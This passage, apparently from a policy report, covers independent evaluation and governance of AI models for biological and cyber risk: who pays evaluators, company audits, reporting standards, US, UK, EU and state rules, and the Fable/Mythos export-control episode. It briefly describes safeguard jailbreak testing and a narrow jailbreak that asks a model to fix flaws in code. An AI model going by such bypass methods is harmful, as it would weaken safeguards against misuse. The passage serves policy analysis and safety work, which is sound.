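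The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

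The two accounts conflict over motive, but both could be partly right about the facts. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, but a particular message may still have broken a rule. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what he sent and what the rules allowed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about answering an evaluator's questions. A contract that says what staff may share with evaluators would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

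### Who should pay the evaluator?

A developer that wants to sell a model has a reason to pay for its testing, but it may prefer a lenient tester. The usual warning comes from financial auditing. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk.

In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. If every client paid the same amount, an auditor would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and eleven to stay under 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

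**Philanthropy.** Grants remove the direct payment and support much of the current work. When Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for work on evaluations in 2025, it expected to give $0.2 million to $5 million per project. A grant of $0.2 million would pay for about a tenth of a laboratory trial like Hong's. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. A donor can also gain too much influence over an evaluator, and the forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder.

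The article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, pay into a common fund for evaluations. An evaluator would then have less reason to please any one company. But the Forum represents the companies being tested. If its members also chose the evaluators, an evaluator who was strict with all of them might still lose work, so the fund would need independent managers.

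A state-funded evaluator doesn't need clients and can afford a larger team. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees. However, governments find it hard to match AI companies' salaries, and a change of political priorities could alter what a public institute tests.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because an insurer loses money if an auditor understates the risk. They found little evidence on how well any of these alternatives work, though a field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that the source of payment affects what auditors report. They recommend urgent research rather than a particular way of paying auditors. Changing who pays would not be enough, because an evaluator with secure funding still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased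 model.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want to replace today's separate, negotiated tests with regular audits of each leading AI company. Auditors would check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and accepted standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

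The main reason to audit a whole company is that an accurate test of one model can still give a misleading picture of the overall danger. A company may have a well-protected public model but also an internal version with fewer safeguards. It may also have excellent filters but poor security, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the filters.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

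- **AAL-1** takes from a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. Auditors rely on much of what the company tells them.
- **AAL-2** takes months. Auditors also interview staff, read internal safety documents and repeat some of the company's tests.
- **AAL-3** lasts for years, with white-box access and the authority to look into anything that worries the auditor.
- **AAL-4** is continuous, and aims to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

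AAL-1 is the best of current practice. METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the first examples. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at these two levels can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to uncover fraud. The two higher levels are not yet feasible.

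Audit results would expire when the audited company made an important change, such as relaxing a filter. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and people moving between auditing firms and AI companies would have to wait before working on an audit. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about what it withheld.

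Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on this kind of evaluation, so requiring audits quickly could produce many superficial ones. Several of the paper's contributors also work for organizations that could gain business from the proposal, including METR and Apollo Research. This is a reason to have people outside the profession set the requirements, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

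The proposal also leaves out many models that scientists use, because it covers only general-purpose systems that are at most a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on DNA could have dangerous abilities and still fall outside the proposal. They say the approach could be adapted to such models.

### What a report has to contain

A fully independent evaluator can still publish a report that nobody can check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-part reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed after consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

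| Part | What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | What danger the test relates to, which scores would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question | To judge whether the test measures anything dangerous |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, and who or what marked the answers | To spot a small or badly marked test |
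| Set-up of the model | The exact version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get its best performance | To tell inability from refusal or lack of effort |
| Model's results | Average or best scores, uncertainty and the number of runs | To see whether a difference could be chance |
| Comparison | How people scored and how the evaluator recruited them, or why there is no human comparison | To know what "better than experts" means |
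| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, any serious disagreements and how long staff had to consider the results before launch | To check whether the results support the decision |

The standard applies to how a test is reported, not to the quality of the test itself. A developer could meet the comparison requirement by disclosing that one of its experts answered only two questions. The comparison would still be weak, but readers could see that.

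Reports from 2025 often left out this kind of information. McCaslin and colleagues note that for its o3 report, OpenAI changed a published benchmark about laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the score with published ones unless the developer explains exactly what it changed. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a controlled trial of whether the model helps people plan to acquire biological weapons, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that such a trial is worth less if outsiders can't examine the method. They also found that some developers claimed above-average human performance without saying which humans they meant, or gave results only for models with safeguards on.

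Brundage and colleagues found similar gaps in what companies say about outside testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without naming who did them. Brundage and colleagues add that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined over time.

SecureBio's 2026 reports on OpenAI's models supply much of what was missing. The GPT-5.5 report gives the dates of access, the versions tested, which safeguards were off, the refusal rates and the margin of error. But in its own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI did not state what result on its simulated laboratory project would be worrying, although STREAM asks developers to do so.

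The people writing these standards are also a fairly small group. SecureBio and METR staff helped write STREAM, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says its staff also contributed to AEF-1. Their experience makes the standards practical, but they have had a large part in defining what counts as good work in their own field.

### Details that are too dangerous to publish

In biology, some of the information that would let readers check a test could also help someone cause harm. A sample question might point to a useful technique, and a full transcript might show how to get past a safeguard. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave such details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body would then add a statement to the report about what it had seen.

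Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or an edited version. METR has already tried a version of this by reading a developer's unedited safety document and then saying publicly whether the deletions in the published version were reasonable.

Government institutes also favour openness with exceptions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a Canadian paper that argues for maximum transparency except for hazardous datasets and methods for defeating safeguards. The paper itself, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to state what risk they are testing for and what kind of user they have in mind. Evaluators can usually publish both without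 revealing anything dangerous, and readers can then tell whether a result applies to a novice or a trained virologist.

With these arrangements, the public has to trust the body that read the full version. Its statement is worth little if it saw only what the developer chose to show it, or if it had only a day to read hundreds of pages. It should therefore report its own access, time and funding, as the original evaluator does.

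## Who can require testing or stop a release?

Outside evaluators can usually test an unreleased model because its developer has agreed to it. A government could instead make testing compulsory, or order a company to hold back or withdraw a model. As of early December 2026, no US federal law required developers to have general-purpose models tested before release. The European Union comes closest to requiring this. However, in June 2026 the US government used an export law to force two Anthropic models offline within hours.

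| Arrangement | Who tests | What they look for | Is it binding? | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Hacking ability | No | The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the developer decides on release |
| Agreements with the US testing centre CAISI | CAISI | National security risks, including biology | No | The developer |
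| White House accord | Company staff and an outside auditor | Whether the company's safety controls work | No | A committee of the company's board |
| US export controls | Nobody has to test | No fixed subject | Yes | The Commerce Department |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Dangerous abilities, including biology and chemistry, and weak safeguards | No | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer and, under the Code, usually outside evaluators | Large-scale risks, including biology and chemistry | The Act is, but signing the Code is optional | The developer at release, then the European Commission |
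| California and New York laws | Anyone the developer chooses | Catastrophic risks | Disclosure is, but outside testing is not | The developer |

### The American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days.

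The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The aim is for defenders to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the model to find them.

Earlier drafts of the order would have given the government 90 days instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run existing benchmarks, but not to repeat a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks. A developer could also offer less than 30 days, since that is the maximum.

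Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a compulsory licence or approval before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the order as voluntary in form but noted that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the framework could miss a danger if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Federal systems that collect sensitive details about models could also attract hackers.

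Officials completed the framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). They met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies at the White House that week (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), but had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small company can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't work out the answer for itself or plan a release around it.

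The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under freedom of information law. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

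Some secrecy is reasonable to protect the test questions, but officials could still publish the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and what can happen afterwards.

### Who checks the NSA?

The NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside the agencies is responsible for catching mistakes. For example, if the NSA's benchmark overestimated a model because the questions had leaked, the developer would see only the results the agency chose to share.

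The proposed remedy is to use federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff who work on both AI and cyber security. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

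Early access to a powerful model is valuable, but the order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get it. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to publish criteria based on what an organization does.

Using the research centres would make the assessment more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department sponsors several of them, and the NSA is part of that department. Their reports would be a more useful check if Congress or another agency also received them. The extra step would also take time, and the whole review may last no more than 30 days.

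### What covers biology?

The executive order does not address biology. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking is often good at biology too, so the government may get early access to many of the models that could be dangerous in biology. But the order does not require anyone to test them for those dangers, and it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

Federal testing for biological risk happens mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has also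 renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The tests cover biosecurity and cyber security, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports.

These agreements are voluntary and do not give CAISI power to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so the public may learn that CAISI tested a model but not what it found.

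The other federal measure that mentions biology is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Staff monitor each model's abilities, including those related to biological and chemical threats. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

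The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline may lead companies that would not otherwise have hired auditors to do so. But an auditor could confirm that a company's biology tests run as planned without assessing whether they are good tests or testing the model itself. The accord also lets companies decide what their controls should look like.

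### Claude Mythos and Fable

The administration's voluntary approach met its first serious difficulty ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Before releasing it more widely, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access so they could strengthen their defences. SecureBio considers this a success, but believes it happened only because a single company chose to act responsibly.

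About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Safeguards were supposed to block most of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

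On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employs, and reportedly gave it 90 minutes to comply. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

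The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Each side had an interest in having its version believed, and neither published enough evidence for outsiders to tell which was right.

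The government allowed a small group of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

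The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the model SecureBio had tested, to approved customers, which is why its June release was restricted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

The episode showed that the US government can stop a release quickly without an AI safety law. Trump's promise not to create a licensing requirement applied only to the order's part on frontier models, so it did not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say a bill requiring approval before release would formalize what the administration already does.

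However, export controls are a poor substitute for a safety procedure. They restrict access to a technology by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone would misuse it. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to use the model for an attack. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. These checks would make a future order less disruptive, but also less effective at stopping misuse by Americans.

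The lack of a settled procedure caused other problems. Nobody had said beforehand what kind of jailbreak would justify a suspension, so Anthropic could not tell from the weeks of testing before launch, some of it by the government, whether the release would be allowed to stand. Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to get the controls lifted, so other developers couldn't learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment.

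SecureBio expects improvisation by officials to be more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity. A hacking tool can be tested on a computer with immediate results, but a biological capability causes harm only after physical laboratory work. Officials would probably see evidence build up gradually that a model helps people do this work, with no single demonstration to settle the question.

### The United Kingdom

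The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and cyber security, and tries to break their safeguards. It is part of the government but has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Its influence comes from its expertise and from developers' willingness to fix what it finds.

This leaves the institute dependent on companies that are mostly American. According to news reports in September 2026, the US government had asked for first access to new models. If developers agree and keep their release dates, the British institute could receive models later and have less time to test them. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers had already called the US government's ability to cut off Fable a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

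### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for such models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold Bloomfield and colleagues suggested for biological models. Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find, but they do not need official approval before release.

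The requirement for an outside evaluator comes from the Code of Practice, not the Act itself. Companies can sign and follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. With two exceptions, they must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests.

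One exception is for a model that is at least as safe as another model that has already been through the process. The developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. This avoids repeating expensive work for minor updates, but a new version might score lower only because it refuses more questions, as some models did in SecureBio's tests.

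The other exception applies when a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this exception could matter in practice, especially for smaller companies.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it has had little time to show how strictly it will apply the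 exceptions.

The Commission's power to stop a model resembles the power the US government used on Fable, but companies know in advance the grounds on which the Commission can act, and they can challenge its decisions in court. A recall would come too late for a model with open weights, because people could already have downloaded copies.

### American states and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine developers that break these rules, but the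 law does not let it block a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and both laws require developers to report serious incidents.

In 2026, Virginia's legislature told a state commission to study whether "independent verification organizations" would be feasible, according to SecureBio. Developers could volunteer to have these expert bodies check their systems against safety benchmarks, and systems that passed would receive a seal of approval. A seal could help customers choose between products, but it would do less to prevent misuse, because someone seeking dangerous help would have no reason to prefer a model with a seal.

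In Congress, 11 AI bills passed through House committees in the summer of 2026, one of which would require outside audits. None had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals as of 4 December:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
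- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. If one passed, officials would no longer have to rely on export controls in a case like Fable's, though most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

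Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill. In its June statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the leaked draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

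### Should testing be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that voluntary arrangements work only to the extent that companies cooperate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made this case to the Senate in September, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The groups asked for safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules.

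A legal requirement would also help with two problems that better contracts may not solve. An evaluator would have less reason to soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model, since the developer couldn't refuse to be tested. A regulator could also require the developer to act on the findings. Voluntary testing can improve a model before launch, as it did when OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found a fault, but OpenAI could have released the model unchanged.

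In the executive order, Trump argues for voluntary cooperation on the grounds that burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation. Someone mainly concerned with safety might accept other reasons for it. Tests of biological capability change every few months, and a law could lock in methods that soon become outdated. A sudden testing requirement could overwhelm the few qualified evaluators. Companies may also share more with an evaluator they trust than with a regulator who could punish them.

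These are stronger arguments against writing detailed tests into law than against requiring tests at all. A law could require an independent evaluation and let a technical body update the methods, much as the EU has put the details into its Code. The concern about small companies doesn't clearly favour the voluntary approach, because under the current American framework the largest companies have seen the rules and many smaller ones have not.

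The leading American developers already accept some government testing, so a mandate would mainly change how deeply their models are tested and what happens after the tests. It could have more effect on a developer that refuses voluntary testing. A purely American mandate would do little about open-weight models published in China, which Axios reported in June were already rivalling Claude Opus 4.8.

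As a compromise, SecureBio suggests that the US government require independent biological testing for any model it buys or uses, and give some legal protection to developers who submit models for testing and deal with the risks found. Many companies want government contracts, so the requirement could reach them without a general licensing law. But developers would benefit from legal protection even if the test were easy, so the government would have to set the standard carefully.

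### Deciding in advance what triggers action

A requirement to test doesn't settle what should happen after a bad result. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi argues for pairing specific warning signs with actions agreed beforehand. For example, in 2023, H5N1 influenza infected a father and daughter in Cambodia and killed the girl. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would trigger an emergency response. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unusual rise, and did not alert the president. The trigger kept them from overreacting, and it would also have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

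For AI, Panjabi proposes three warning signs, each with a response:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. Independent evaluators should test models for this before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. Biological design tools should have watermarks and tracing so that investigators can find the source.
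- Evidence shows that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines should screen more customers and orders.

These are better triggers than a high benchmark score because they concern what people can do in the physical world, but they still need numerical thresholds and a named decision-maker. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models might have halved or doubled the beginners' success rate, and officials could argue for months about whether such an uncertain result met the first trigger. Some of the responses also have to start before the triggers are met, because evaluators who wait for evidence of the first one before testing models will probably find it only after a release.

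Triggers would have helped with Fable. For example, the Commerce Department could have announced beforehand that it would suspend a model if a jailbreak let it complete most of a fixed set of hacking tasks, but would give the developer a week to fix a jailbreak that let it complete only a few. Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about the facts, but an independent evaluator could have resolved the disagreement by running the tasks, perhaps within a day.

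An international group made a similar recommendation in November. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for thresholds set in advance wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and for ways to limit a model, return to an earlier version or shut it down. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed. Even those arrangements could not shut down copies of an open-weight model, so any threshold for such models has to be something an evaluator can measure before release.

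## Which scientific models should be tested, and who would see to it?

Most of the rules in force in late 2026 apply to general-purpose models from large companies, but far more groups build specialised models for biology. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, surveyed 1,196 models released since about September 2024, including biological AI models, research agents and the leading general-purpose models. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% had a documented test of a risk-related ability.

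Most of the models with a risk assessment or a risk-related test were leading general-purpose models. Among the rest, only about 12 had a risk assessment and about nine had a risk-related test. At least one safeguard was in place for 95% of the leading models, compared with 1.4% of the others, or about 17 models.

### What the survey could miss

Epoch AI's researchers searched academic databases and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. They used language models to discard the irrelevant ones and extract details from the rest. They then checked by hand the entries for the 72 models they considered most notable, as well as every entry that listed a safeguard. Checking the listed safeguards catches those that the language models reported wrongly, but not those they missed, so the remaining errors probably make safeguards look rarer than they are.

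The researchers counted a safeguard only if the paper described a concrete action, so a statement that the benefits outweighed the risks did not count. The rule is sensible, but a laboratory that consulted a biosecurity expert and didn't mention it in the paper would appear to have done nothing. The survey also left out about 165 papers that the researchers would have had to buy individually, and it included few of the models that drug companies build for their own use.

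These omissions are unlikely to change the overall result. Even if the number of specialised models with safeguards were five times what the survey found, the share would be only about 7%. Epoch AI also did not judge whether the safeguards work, so Evo 2 counts as having one despite the weaknesses in its data exclusion.

The other 98.6% are not necessarily dangerous, however. About half the models in the survey design proteins or small molecules, and many of these could do little harm. The survey shows that developers seldom report checking for danger, but it doesn't show how many had a reason to check.

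### Why current rules miss these models

Universities build the vast majority of the models in the survey, although companies are more prominent among the 72 notable ones. The California law and the White House accord cover only large companies, so they miss most of these models. Thresholds based on training compute also miss most of them. The largest training runs for specialised biological models used about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the one proposed in *Science* in 2024.

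A voluntary agreement would also be harder to organize than one among a few AI companies. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that self-regulation is less likely to succeed when many research groups in different countries build the models. In Epoch AI's survey, 29% of the models with a known origin came from collaborations between countries.

### Choosing the few that need testing

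Evaluators could not test a thousand models properly, and most would not be worth the effort. To help decide which models to test, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how the team chose and rated the tools. The team found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions, of which 367 might have had frontier capabilities. It selected 57 of these to cover a range of tasks and designs.

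RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates each tool by combining its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. A capability is a more immediate concern in a finished tool that anyone can download than in a prototype that only its inventors can run. The report rated 13 of the 57 tools red, indicating high concern, and another 15 amber, meaning that someone should examine them case by case. More than 60% of the red tools were open source.

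The index can be used to decide what to test, and Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools. More tools than the 13 rated red may need this, because the team left 310 tools on its shortlist unrated. If the proportion of red tools were the same among those as among the rated ones, the total would be about 84.

A rating that includes availability can also mislead a developer who is deciding whether to release a model. The model could get a reassuring score simply because it isn't available yet. For this decision, the developer should rate the model as if it were already public.

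Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the published index doesn't name the 57 tools. They interpret this as a precaution, since a list of the most worrying tools could help someone looking for one. But it also means a university can't look up whether one of its own models is rated red.

RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that should partly solve this problem. It will track new tools continuously, using a language model to read technical descriptions and flag tools for experts to review. The public will see summaries, while trusted governments will get detailed assessments. Developers will be able to enter a model's characteristics and release plans into a calculator that estimates its risk and suggests safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

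### Compute, data or capability?

A rule based on training compute is easy to apply because a developer can estimate compute before training starts. But GovAI considers it an open question how well compute predicts a biological tool's risk, and Epoch AI thinks progress in the field depends more on data availability and quality. A lower threshold would cover large, harmless models and still miss a small one trained on sensitive measurements.

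Training data is a better guide to what a model might learn, and developers also know their data before training. A rule based on training data would still produce false alarms. ESM 2, for example, was trained on viral proteins but predicts the effects of their mutations poorly. The rule could also miss a model that generalizes from harmless data to dangerous tasks.

Selecting models for testing based on what developers claim the models can do addresses the danger most directly. But a developer may not know what a model can do until after training. If ambitious claims led to compulsory testing, developers would also have a reason to describe their models more modestly.

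These methods would work better in sequence. A funder could use the planned training data to identify projects that need attention, and an evaluator could then use the finished model's apparent abilities to decide how thoroughly to test it. Testing widely used base models would also help, since developers made about one in five of the surveyed models by further training an existing one. ESM 2 alone was the starting point for 58. As with Evo 2, however, a reassuring test of the base model would not show that every model built from it is safe.

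### What US research policy covers

Governments already oversee dangerous biological research, so they could extend that oversight to models. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy on which Pannu and colleagues based their list of dangerous capabilities. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by making it spread more easily, and that could seriously harm society. An independent government-wide body must review any project that might have such a result before an agency can fund it.

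Purely computational research is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", such as an institution on a government list. The exemption covers building models and using them to design new biological agents. A laboratory with a federal grant could therefore train a model to predict immune escape and publish the weights without this review. It would need the review if it then proposed to make one of the predicted viruses and the work met the policy's definitions.

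The policy may still affect models indirectly, because its funding ban on laboratory work could cover some of the experiments that would produce the most sensitive training data. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with the ban.

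A second federal measure, published on 5 November, covers the step from digital design to physical DNA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. Its duties apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to the developers of design tools. The measure is close to what Baker and Church recommended, but it does not require the models to be tested.

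### Funders, universities, journals and hosting sites

Funders can act earliest because they can set conditions before a project begins, and they can also pay for the work needed to meet them. US agencies already require applicants for life sciences grants, including those in bioinformatics, to state in writing whether their project might be dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency could add a question about the data and purpose of any model the project will produce. Charitable foundations could ask their grantees the same question, but companies that use their own money would not have to answer it.

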